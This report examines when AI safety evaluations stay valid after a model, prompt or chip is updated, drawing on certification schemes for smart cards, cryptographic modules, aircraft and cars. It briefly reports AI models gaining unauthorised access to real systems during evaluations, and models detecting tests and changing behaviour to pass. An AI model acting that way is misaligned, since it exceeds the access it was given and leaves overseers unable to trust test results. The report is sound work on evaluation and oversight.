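# Certifying AI models and chips so that safety evaluations stay valid when they are updated

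## What does it mean for a safety evaluation to carry over to a new model or chip?

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a set of tests of the harm it could do. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. Each result describes one model in one configuration at one time. Afterwards, the developer rewrites the model's instructions, trains it further, moves it to newer chips and, often within months, replaces it. A result *carries over* when regulators, auditors or customers accept it as evidence about a version that nobody tested. Researchers have begun to work out when these groups should accept a result, and what a certificate recording that decision would have to contain.

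### Evaluations, audits and certificates

Dangerous-capability tests measure the limit of what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or help an amateur make a biological weapon. Testers draw out that ability, a process called elicitation, with careful prompting, software tools, extra training and plenty of computing time. They may also remove the model's guardrails first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a version without guardrails shows the worst case if the guardrails fail.

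Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, such as lie or take actions nobody assigned to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this from ability, because proof that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. Safeguard tests measure the protections around the model, usually by having people try to get past them.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' published safety frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation before the developer adds protections. Once protections are in place, they require an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. One release may therefore rest on results for both the unprotected model and the protected system, and a later change can invalidate one set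 of results without affecting the other.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. An audit is broader. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Usage varies, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* treats assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related practices. A certificate is a statement by a named body that an identified object met stated requirements under stated conditions, with terms for its expiry or withdrawal. It matters greatly which object the certificate names, because people rely on the certificate instead of repeating the work.

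### The layers of a deployed system

Users always interact with a model through a deployed system, and a developer can change any layer of that system without changing the others.

| Layer | What it does | A change to this layer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | A chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU or a TPU, that carries out the arithmetic | The provider moves the service to a newer chip |
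| Serving software | Loads the model, groups users' requests and schedules the arithmetic | An engineer installs a new release |
| Weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that the model learned in training | The developer trains the model further |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | The developer adds a sentence about legal advice |
| Tools, memory and permissions | Let the model search the web, run code or act on accounts | A customer grants access to a database |
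| Filters and monitors | Separate programs that block or flag inputs and outputs | The developer makes a filter less strict |
| Routing | Decides which of several models answers a request | The provider sends easy questions to a smaller model |

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, points out that retained memory, tool policies and workflows can alter what a system does even if the weights stay the same. It recommends testing each update in the configuration the developer will deploy.

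*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test format (multiple choice, for example). It concludes that tests of the model alone give an inaccurate picture of a model that will work as an agent, taking many steps with tools. The paper studied test methods rather than model updates, but its finding is relevant to updates too, because the original score may not apply once a customer wraps a tested model in agent software.

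A fault in one layer can invalidate the assumptions behind a test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a partner's misconfiguration had provided it. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed this error. Brinsa argues that approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls, so that an agent allowed to send email is not covered by the approval given to an assistant that only drafts it. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that a certification should specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which users reach the model.

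### Three conditions for carry-over

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines arguments that combine an AI test result with another claim. Two findings can each be sound and still not support a joint conclusion. They can be combined only if they match in the object tested, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered, or if separate evidence connects them despite a mismatch. For an updated AI system, these requirements reduce to identity, behaviour and relevance.

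**Identity.** The version in service must be the one the evaluators tested, or one derived from it with a record of each step. A shared name is not enough because, as Reynolds notes, developers test and customers use what both call "the model", which hides any differences between the versions. A further problem is whether outsiders can check the link between the tested version and the one in service, and *Silent Updates* (2026) scored AI providers on this.

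**Behaviour.** The new version must behave as the old one did, within a stated tolerance. An average score is a poor measure of this because changes on different items can cancel out. Suppose testers give both versions the same *n* items, and δᵢ is the change in score on item *i*. The net change is (1/*n*)Σδᵢ, while the average size of the changes is (1/*n*)Σ|δᵢ|. For example, if 100 harmful requests are each scored 1 when refused and 0 when answered, and the new version refuses five that the old one answered and answers five that the old one refused, the net change is zero but the average size of the changes is 0.1.

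Reynolds reports such a gap in a published dataset whose creators had added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change was 0.0068 and the median item-level change was 0.0678, about ten times as large. Because the questions changed and the models did not, the dataset shows how much item-level change an average can hide, but not how often updates cause such change. A usable tolerance has to specify the inputs, the measure, the largest acceptable difference and the confidence that testers need. Even a perfect match would establish only stability, not safety, because the result would also carry over if the old and new versions gave the same ten dangerous answers.

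The test must stay **relevant**, meaning that it still measures the risk that matters. It can stop doing so even if the model hasn't changed, because customers find new uses for the model or attackers find new methods. It can also stop doing so because models improve. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes evaluators' concern that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them and change their behaviour to pass. A test that measured an older model's usual behaviour might then measure only how its successor behaves when it notices the test.

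*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, would have test designers state in advance what makes a test valid for new models and which events require them to reconsider it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, similarly limits the reuse of safety evidence to cases where the assumptions and statistical bounds behind it still hold.

### Five changes to one model

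A fictional developer tests the dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards of its model M on accelerator A, then makes five changes. Whether the law requires it to test again is a separate question from whether the old evidence still applies.

(a) The developer edits the system prompt. The weights and the chip stay the same, and comparing the old and new prompts shows exactly what changed. The new instructions may make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request or to act without asking. The edit therefore casts more doubt on a behavioural test that used the developer's old system prompt than on a capability test that used its own prompts.

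(b) The developer compresses M by storing each weight at lower precision, in fewer bits, so that the model costs less to run. The procedure is known, so the developer can document how the compressed version was derived from M. But a great many of the weights have changed slightly, so the compressed version may not behave as M did.

(c) The developer moves the service to accelerator B. The weights are identical, but a different chip may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so behaviour is in doubt again. Identity is also in doubt for anyone outside the company, since they would need evidence that the new machines run M and not some other model.

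(d) The developer fine-tunes M on medical questions, which means training it further on a narrow body of material. The derivation remains traceable. Behaviour is in doubt because the fine-tuning is meant to change the model's answers about medicine, and the developer must check whether it also changed other answers. Relevance is also in doubt because patients and doctors will bring requests that the original tests may not have included.

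(e) The developer releases a successor from a new training run. Identity, behaviour and relevance are all in doubt. The successor may share data and methods with M, but no documented operation turns M's weights into the new ones. The developer built it to perform differently. Tests hard enough to find M's limits may be too easy to find the successor's limits.

### Why developers and regulators want carry-over

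Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. They also have little time to work. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to examine its Astra model before release, but gave it four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, states that they often take 20 business days or more. At 20 days each, testing the five changes to M one after another would take 100 business days.

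Cost is also a constraint, because examining a frontier system closely can be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to measure model usage, in one investigation. METR was investigating a security incident, so this figure is not a guide to the price of a routine test.

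Safety evaluation also delays releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its new safety cases, and its demand for stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, slow its releases, which the company says it accepts in return for greater confidence. But delay can itself be unsafe. A developer that discovers a way around its filter wants to deploy a repaired one within a day. If every change voids the evaluation, the developer must either run a system without a valid evaluation or leave a known hole open. Brundage and colleagues want certification to respond to material changes, but they also advise auditors not to overreact to updates.

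Reynolds seems right that frequent releases do not oblige anyone to repeat every part of an evaluation, and that the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is and how broad a claim the evidence must support. Reynolds also seems right that frequent releases do not make evidence about an earlier model apply by default, so whoever wants to reuse it must still show that it applies.

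That burden is reasonable because a needless retest takes weeks and money, while wrongly carrying a result over could lead to deaths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a typical commitment in which the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suppose M tested below that threshold, and a regulator lets the result stand for a successor that is above it. The developer would then not be prompted to add the protections that the successor needs.

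Mistakes can also spread, because companies build one model into many products. Reynolds warns that a single unsupported inference can cause the same failure in all of them. Sellers of legal-research software advertised it as free of hallucinations, or invented statements, based on how they had built it, but a later study measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Carrying over a result also carries over whatever the original evaluators missed. Brinsa quotes what Anthropic wrote after its models' unauthorised attacks: "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us."

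### Certificates now in force

Searches of news reports and research papers up to early December 2026 found no certificate in force that carries a safety evaluation of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) over to a new version or a new chip. The searches may have missed one.

Existing certificates don't cover whether a safety evaluation carries over to a new model or chip. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution, which already certified whole organisations under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, launched a certificate for how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product. It also began testing finished applications built on language models. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes no provision for extending a frontier-model evaluation to a later version. *Mapping General-Purpose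 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the most explicit third-party certification scheme in its sample was at the Dubai International Financial Centre, where it rests on a data protection commissioner's existing powers. According to Stan, California's SB 813 would, by 2028, certify the organisations that verify AI rather than the models.

Outside scrutiny of frontier developers is growing in other forms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get deep access to OpenAI's internal systems and will produce assessments and published reports. Six American companies have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news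 agency Sputnik. Governments have limited capacity to go further. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were better at setting up institutions than at technical evaluation, verification and compliance.

Brundage and colleagues have proposed certificates that automatically become invalid when the assumptions behind them change. They acknowledge that the field has not agreed on what should trigger re-certification, including how large a change in capability would require it.

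## How do other industries keep a certificate valid when the product changes?

Smart cards, encryption software, airliners and cars all change after they are approved, through security patches, new chips, new engines and software updates. Their certifiers have rules for which changes require a new evaluation, a question the AI field has not settled. Each industry accepts some of the old evidence for the new version, and each has had to decide who may judge that a change is harmless.

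### Common Criteria: maintenance or re-evaluation

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The developer writes a "security target", which sets out the security claims for one product. A laboratory tests the product against those claims, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The certificate covers the "target of evaluation", which may be the whole product or part of it.

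In the European Union's version of Common Criteria, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires certificate holders to promise that whatever they sell under the certificate is "strictly identical" to the certified product. A product is no longer identical after a security patch, so Common Criteria has a procedure called assurance continuity for deciding how much of the earlier evaluation still applies. The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) set out the procedure's minimum requirements in *Assurance Continuity* (2021).

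The developer starts with the certified version and all the evidence the laboratory received about it. It describes every change to the product and its development environment. It then goes through the evidence item by item, from the design documents to the test records and the vulnerability analysis, and identifies what each change affects. It submits these findings to the certification body in an impact analysis report.

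The certification body decides whether the changes are minor or major. A change is minor if it affects assurance so little that no independent evaluator needs to repeat any work. After a minor change, the product goes through *maintenance*, in which the certification body adds the new version to the certificate's public listing and publishes a short report of what changed. After a major change, the product needs *re-evaluation*. A laboratory examines the changed product, reusing earlier results for the parts that stayed the same, and the certification body issues a new certificate. Later changes are compared with this certified version.

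Replacing the hardware under a certified program is probably a minor change if the hardware lies outside the target of evaluation and its interface with the program stays the same. If the interface changes too, the change is probably major. Adding a security function is major because it changes the claims, while a bug fix can be either. CCDB warns that the size of an edit does not reliably indicate its effect on assurance, because a change to a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects and a widespread change can have none. It concludes that no fixed method can sort minor changes from major ones.

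*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines minor and major changes in EU law. A minor change "does not adversely impact" the assurance that the certificate expresses, and a major change "may adversely impact" it. On this wording, a change whose effect is unknown is major. The regulation's preamble gives repairs to exploitable vulnerabilities as an example of major changes. Two days later, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published practical examples in its *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025).

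Under this wording, compressing the fictional model M would count as a major change until tests showed otherwise, because a description of the compression method could not prove that the compression was harmless.

Small changes can also add up. CCDB classes a set of minor changes as major if their combined effect on security is major. Japan's certification body, IPA, tells developers who repeat maintenance to compare the newest version with both the originally certified version and its immediate predecessor. Otherwise, a product could become very different from what the laboratory tested through a series of changes that each look harmless.

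Maintenance does not include checking whether attackers have learned anything new. Common Criteria has a separate procedure for this, called re-assessment, in which the laboratory updates its vulnerability analysis of an unchanged product and runs new penetration tests where necessary. Under the European Commission's rules, a product that passes can keep its certificate or receive one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. An AI developer faces the same situation when users find a new way around an unchanged model's safeguards.

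Certificates also expire. The EU limit is five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. CCDB's 2021 rules generally allowed maintenance for two years after certification, and a later version extended this to the certificate's expiry date, according to the version history in CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), a Japanese translation of the requirements. Maintenance does not change the expiry date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*. A developer therefore cannot rely on an old evaluation indefinitely by making only minor changes.

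### Composite evaluation: certified software on a certified chip

A smart card consists of a chip and its software, often made by different companies. Retesting the chip for every new piece of software would be wasteful. But the chip's certificate alone reveals little about the finished card, because some of the chip's protections work only if the software activates or configures them.

Composite evaluation deals with both problems. The Joint Interpretation Library, a collection of guidance for Common Criteria certification, gives a full account in *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018). It works as follows:

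1. A laboratory evaluates the chip, and a certification body certifies it. The laboratory also writes a confidential report for later reuse, covering the attacks it considered and the results of its penetration tests.
2. The chip maker gives the software developer instructions for using the chip's protections.
3. The software developer shows that the security claims for the finished card are compatible with those for the chip. The software may rely only on chip functions that the chip's evaluation covered.
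4. A laboratory checks that the card combines the correct certified versions with the correct settings and that the software follows the chip maker's instructions. It then tests the finished card, including by attacking it.
5. A certification body certifies the card, provided that the chip's certificate is still valid.

The laboratory must still do the checks on the combination even if the software already has its own certificate. Common Criteria has another method for joining two certified products, which evaluates the interaction between them. The newer guidance, *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), notes that this method supports claims only about attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability. Composite evaluation can support claims about the most capable attackers the scheme considers.

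The confidential report goes to the laboratory that tests the card but not to the software developer. Others can therefore rely on the evidence without learning the chip maker's trade secrets. A similar arrangement could help AI companies that want to combine their systems without giving one another their test results.

The chip evidence also goes out of date. The laboratory must submit its full results for the card within 18 months of the chip report. If the card relies on a chain of earlier evaluations, the 18 months start from the oldest report. The certification body can demand a re-assessment of the chip sooner if there is a major advance in attack methods. If the chip changes, the body that certified the chip assesses the change first, and the body that certified the card uses that assessment to decide how the change affects the card.

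According to the Joint Interpretation Library, the method can in principle be applied to any secure IT product that contains an independently evaluated component. An AI model on an accelerator has a similar structure, but the chip's certificate would have to cover the properties that the model's behaviour depends on.

### FIPS 140-3: tested and vendor-affirmed platforms

FIPS 140-3 is the North American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. Accredited laboratories test the modules. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs with its Canadian counterpart, then validates them. Each certificate lists the vendor, the module's version and its operational environment (the platform the laboratory tested it on).

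NIST explains in *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* that when a vendor applies a security patch to a validated module, the original version stays validated but the patched version is not, because nobody has tested the changed code. The rule is consistent but awkward, since a module with a known vulnerability can be validated while its repaired version is not.

A vendor can seek revalidation without starting again. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) lists separate routes for changes that do not affect security, new operational environments, rebranded products and publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. A later edition, the *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*, adds interim validation for full submissions. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* describes when several hardware modules can share one certificate. NIST sorts the permitted differences between these modules into equivalency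 categories and specifies regression tests, which check that a change has not broken what worked before.

*Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), by the testing laboratory atsec, describes a vendor's options for moving a module to new hardware under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. In the more demanding option, a laboratory checks that the move does not affect anything relevant to security, tests the module on the new platform and sends its assessment to the CMVP. If the CMVP approves, it adds the platform to the certificate without changing the expiry date.

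Alternatively, the vendor can affirm that the module works on the new platform. That platform then appears in the security policy attached to the certificate's listing but not on the certificate itself. The FIPS 140-3 manual still allows vendor-affirmed environments.

The CMVP vouches for a module only in the configuration that a laboratory tested. The CMVP does not claim that the module works correctly or generates strong keys on platforms the certificate does not name. The platform can affect key strength because software modules often draw randomness from the machine they run on, and predictable randomness produces weak keys. The vendor may have good reasons for its affirmation, but the customer has no independent test result.

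If an AI certificate followed this approach, it would list the accelerators on which evaluators had tested M. The developer could list other accelerators separately, and customers would know that only the developer vouched for those.

Validation lasts for a limited time and can be slow to obtain. NIST (2022) kept validated modules on its active list for five years and reported a significant backlog.

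### Aviation: inherited approval and the 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves a design. When it changes the design, it can ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to amend the existing certificate. The changed product rule, in section 21.101 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, determines which safety standards then apply.

When a manufacturer changes a certified aircraft design, the change and the areas it affects must by default meet the standards in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the area in question, or if meeting the current standard would add little safety or be impractical. The FAA must consider a change together with earlier relevant changes to the design. A change is automatically significant if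 it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Under section 21.19, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole design again.

The FAA also lets applicants reuse evidence about a software component from one aircraft to another. Its Advisory Circular 20-148 (2004) covers components such as an operating system that several avionics makers build into their equipment. The FAA first accepts the component as part of an actual certification project. Later applicants can reuse the evidence if they leave the component unchanged and stay within its documented assumptions and limits. The component's developer must disclose those limits and any safety concerns about its interfaces, and each applicant must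 complete the remaining verification in its own system.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how a new hazard can be missed when a changed product inherits an earlier approval. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX 8 in 2017 by amending the same type certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

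MCAS read one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. During development, Boeing changed the software so that it could move the stabiliser further and operate at lower speeds. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would quickly recognise a false activation and respond as they would to an older, familiar fault, but the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

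The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel the FAA convened, reported in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents submitted to the FAA. It also criticised the changed product rule for directing attention to individual changes and the areas around them, and recommended assessing every change for its effect on the whole aircraft. The hazard came from a combination of the new software, a single sensor and old assumptions about pilots, so examining each part separately could miss it.

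Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. It also required the FAA to re-examine the assumptions behind amended type certificates and to revise its rules so that reviewers consider the whole aircraft. The Act set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system. Congress later exempted the MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add other safeguards.

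The closest parallel in AI is a developer giving a tested model a new tool. Each may have passed its own tests, but the danger lies in what the model does with the tool when it receives false information.

### Cars: UN Regulation 156

In many countries a car model needs type approval before its manufacturer can sell it, and manufacturers now change cars already on the road by sending them software updates. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers both the update and the organisation that issues it.

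The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the processes it uses to plan, document and deliver updates. This certificate lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the new software affects any system that has type approval and record its reasoning. If it does, the manufacturer takes the change to the approval authority, which may extend the existing approval, ask for further tests or require a new approval.

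An identifier called the RXSWIN links a car's approval to its software. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so R79SWIN covers the software relevant to approval under Regulation 79, on steering. The manufacturer must change the identifier whenever a software change leads to an extended or new approval. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software versions behind each identifier, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. Inspectors can read the identifier through the car's standard diagnostic port. If the car does not store it, the manufacturer must declare the relevant software versions and make those readable.

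A vehicle's software identification number (RXSWIN) can stay the same after an update if the manufacturer correctly finds that the update does not affect an approved characteristic, so one number can cover several builds. An inspector therefore depends on the manufacturer's register and on its judgement of which changes were relevant. AI providers could adopt a similar number, but it would be only as trustworthy as their decisions about when to change it.

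### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | What is identified | Who classifies a change | What is retested | When the certificate lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A product version, or a defined part of it, and its security claims | The certification body, using the developer's impact analysis | Minor change: the developer's own tests. Major change: the laboratory examines the affected parts | At expiry, up to five years in the EU unless an authority allows longer, or on withdrawal |
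| Composite evaluation | Exact versions and settings of chip and software | The chip's certification body for a chip change, then the card's | The finished card, reusing chip evidence up to 18 months old | Validity depends on the chip's certificate |
| FIPS 140-3 | Module version, vendor and tested platform | The laboratory proposes and the CMVP decides. The vendor alone can affirm a platform | The changed parts or the new platform. The CMVP requires no laboratory test of a vendor-affirmed platform | Normally after five years on the active list |
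| Changed product rule | An aircraft design and the standards it met | The FAA, on the manufacturer's application | The change and the areas it affects | No fixed expiry. It ends on surrender, suspension or revocation |
| UN Regulation 156 | Approval-relevant software, through the RXSWIN | The manufacturer first, then the approval authority if an approved system is affected | Whatever the authority requires for the affected system | Up to three years for the update management certificate. Vehicle approval continues unless an authority withdraws it |

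In every scheme, the developer supplies most of the information about a change because it knows the product best, but it also benefits from calling the change minor. Common Criteria limits this conflict of interest by having a certification body decide whether the change is minor, whereas UN Regulation 156 lets the manufacturer decide first and relies on checks of its processes and records. Medical-device regulators approve some planned changes in advance.

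### What the schemes presuppose

All of these schemes need a specification. A certification body can call a change minor because the security target states what must remain true. Airworthiness standards and the FIPS standard serve the same purpose for aircraft and cryptographic modules. An AI model has no comparable specification of how it should respond to every input, and its evaluation records only how it performed on a sample of tasks. A developer can still write narrower claims, for example that the model refuses a defined class of requests at a stated rate, and a certificate could cover only those claims.

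The schemes also need *traceable components*, so that a reviewer can see which evidence a change affects. An AI provider can meet this requirement for much of the deployed system by recording the exact system prompt, filter version, serving software, accelerator and weights file. But it cannot trace which weights make M refuse to help with a weapon, so it cannot tell from a list of changed weights whether its refusal tests still apply.

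The hardest requirement for AI models to meet is that a change should have *bounded effects*. Replacing the hardware under a Common Criteria product can be a minor change because the interface between them stays the same. But fine-tuning M on medical questions adjusts weights that also produce its answers about chemistry and computer security. Editing the system prompt doesn't change the weights, but it changes the input to every request. In both cases the developer knows exactly what it changed but still has to measure how far the effects reach.

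Conventional engineering does not always meet these requirements either, as the 737 MAX showed. But engineering reviewers can usually start from a diagram of the product and argue that a change leaves some parts unaffected. Reviewers of a change to a model's weights would have to start by testing the whole model. A successor model from a new training run is closer to the case in section 21.19, where the authority has to investigate almost everything again.

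## What can version numbers and compatibility rules from computing do for AI models?

Software developers replace components at least as often as AI companies replace models, and they seldom ask a certifier first. Instead, they use version numbers and compatibility rules, which let customers judge whether an old program will still work after an update. AI developers have adopted version numbers, but they find it harder to make the compatibility promises that software developers attach to them.

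### Promises about an interface

Under semantic versioning, each software release has a three-part number, such as 2.4.1. The developer first declares a public interface, which lists the commands that other programs may use and what each one does. The developer then raises the last part (the patch number) for a bug fix that leaves the interface intact, the middle part (the minor number) for an addition that existing programs can ignore, and the first part (the major number) for a change that may break existing programs. A program written for version 2.4.1 should therefore work with 2.9.0 but may fail with 3.0.0.

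Chip makers make a similar promise. An instruction set is the list of operations a processor can carry out, with a defined effect for each. A new chip that implements the same instruction set can run old programs without anyone recompiling them. Engineers call this binary compatibility, and it is why a current PC can run some programs from the 1990s.

NVIDIA has detailed rules of this kind for CUDA, the platform for running software on its accelerators. Each NVIDIA chip has a "compute capability", a number with a major and a minor part. Machine code compiled for capability 8.0 also runs on a chip with capability 8.6, but not on one with 9.0. To support later generations, developers can also ship their program in PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA's driver translates for the newer chip. This does not work if the PTX uses features specific to one chip design. Newer drivers also run programs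 built with older CUDA tools.

These rules cover whether a program will run, but not whether its arithmetic will give identical results. NVIDIA's documentation for cuBLAS, its library for matrix calculations, guarantees bit-for-bit repeatable results only within one version of the library, on chips with the same architecture and number of processing units. If the fictional developer moves its model M from accelerator A to accelerator B, CUDA's rules may assure it that M's software will run, but it still needs evidence that M gives the same answers.

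### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A content hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An evaluator can print the hash of M's weights in its report, and anyone with a copy of the weights can check whether it matches.

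A digital signature shows who vouches for a model's files. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models. The signing software hashes each of the model's files, including the weights and configuration, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Users can then detect an altered or missing file.

A bill of materials lists a product's components and where they came from. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats for software bills of materials, now cover AI models, so a developer can record the base model, training datasets and software libraries used to build a release. If someone later finds a fault in a dataset, its users can search these records for affected models.

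All three tools help establish identity, but a hash doesn't measure how much behaviour has changed. Compressing M changes the hash of its weights even if its answers hardly differ. Editing the system prompt leaves that hash the same, even if M starts answering requests it used to refuse, so the prompt, filters and serving software need their own hashes. People who use M through an online service cannot hash its files because they never receive them.

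Haynes (2026), in *Adaptive Domain Models*, proposes that each candidate model for an update come with its own test results and error bounds. The installation process would keep that evidence linked to the version serving requests. Haynes designed the scheme for small specialised models with declared physical constraints and has not yet tested it. A general-purpose model has few constraints of that kind to check.

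### What a model's version number reveals

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, using data from March 2024. A sample of 384 models had 148 different naming conventions. Only 6.64% of models had explicit version information. File hashes showed that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the model's version name nor its documentation.

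Among models with version numbers in their names, major versions averaged 31 changes and minor versions 10. But when the researchers sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no statistically significant difference between major and minor versions. They infer that developers often choose the numbers arbitrarily. Hugging Face has no official versioning scheme, and the researchers applied the labels "major" and "minor" themselves, so the finding doesn't show that developers broke a promise. But a regulator could not use these numbers to decide which models to retest.

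Ajibode and colleagues want developers to adopt something closer to semantic versioning and to record versions in a model's documentation or configuration file. That would make silent changes easier to spot, but it would not settle what counts as a major change to a model.

A language model's declared interface is usually little more than text in and text out. A developer can completely retrain the model without changing that interface, so the result could count as a patch under the software rule. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics, and compared two preview versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the final release of June 2025. On some topics, including committing physical violence, the final release made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. This improvement followed the researchers'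 report to Google, but customers could not have learned of it from the version number, which stayed at 2.5. Some services also offer an alias, a stable name that the provider can later point to a different snapshot (a fixed version of the model).

Semantic versioning could cover behaviour only if the developer declared which behaviours it promises to keep, with a test and a tolerance for each. A version that failed a test would be a major version. Even then, the software rule that a new feature is a minor change if it breaks no old ones would mislead, because additions can matter more for safety than breakages. If a new version of M gains the ability to write working computer exploits, every old use of M may continue as before, yet the earlier test of its hacking ability no longer applies.

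### Counting what an update breaks

Researchers have also tried to define compatibility by a model's answers. Bansal and colleagues argued for this approach in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). People who work with an AI system learn when to trust it. A doctor might learn that a system is reliable for elderly patients and check its advice only for young ones. If an update makes the system more accurate overall but moves some of its errors to elderly patients, the doctor will miss those errors, and the doctor and the system together may do worse than before.

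Srivastava and colleagues extended this work in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020). They found that incompatible answers can appear even when the training data stay the same, because training involves randomness. They measured compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

Most later work counts the losses. A *negative flip* is a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the old model passes 900 of 1,000 items and the new one passes 920, yet 40 of the items that the old model passed now fail:

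| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The score rose by 20 because the new model got 60 items right that the old model had got wrong, and got 40 wrong that the old model had got right. Those 40 are negative flips. The two total scores alone show only that there were between 0 and 80 of them.

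Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, a study from Apple, divide by all the items:

NFR = (1/*N*) Σ 1[old model right and new model wrong on item *i*]

Here *N* is the number of items, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The example gives 40/1,000, or 4.0%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%. Srivastava and colleagues measure the share of those items that the new model also gets right, which is 860/900, or 95.6%. The choice of denominator matters more when the old model is weak. If the old model had passed only 100 items and the new model failed 40 of those, the two negative flip rates would be 4% and 40%. A certificate that limits negative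 flips therefore has to specify the denominator.

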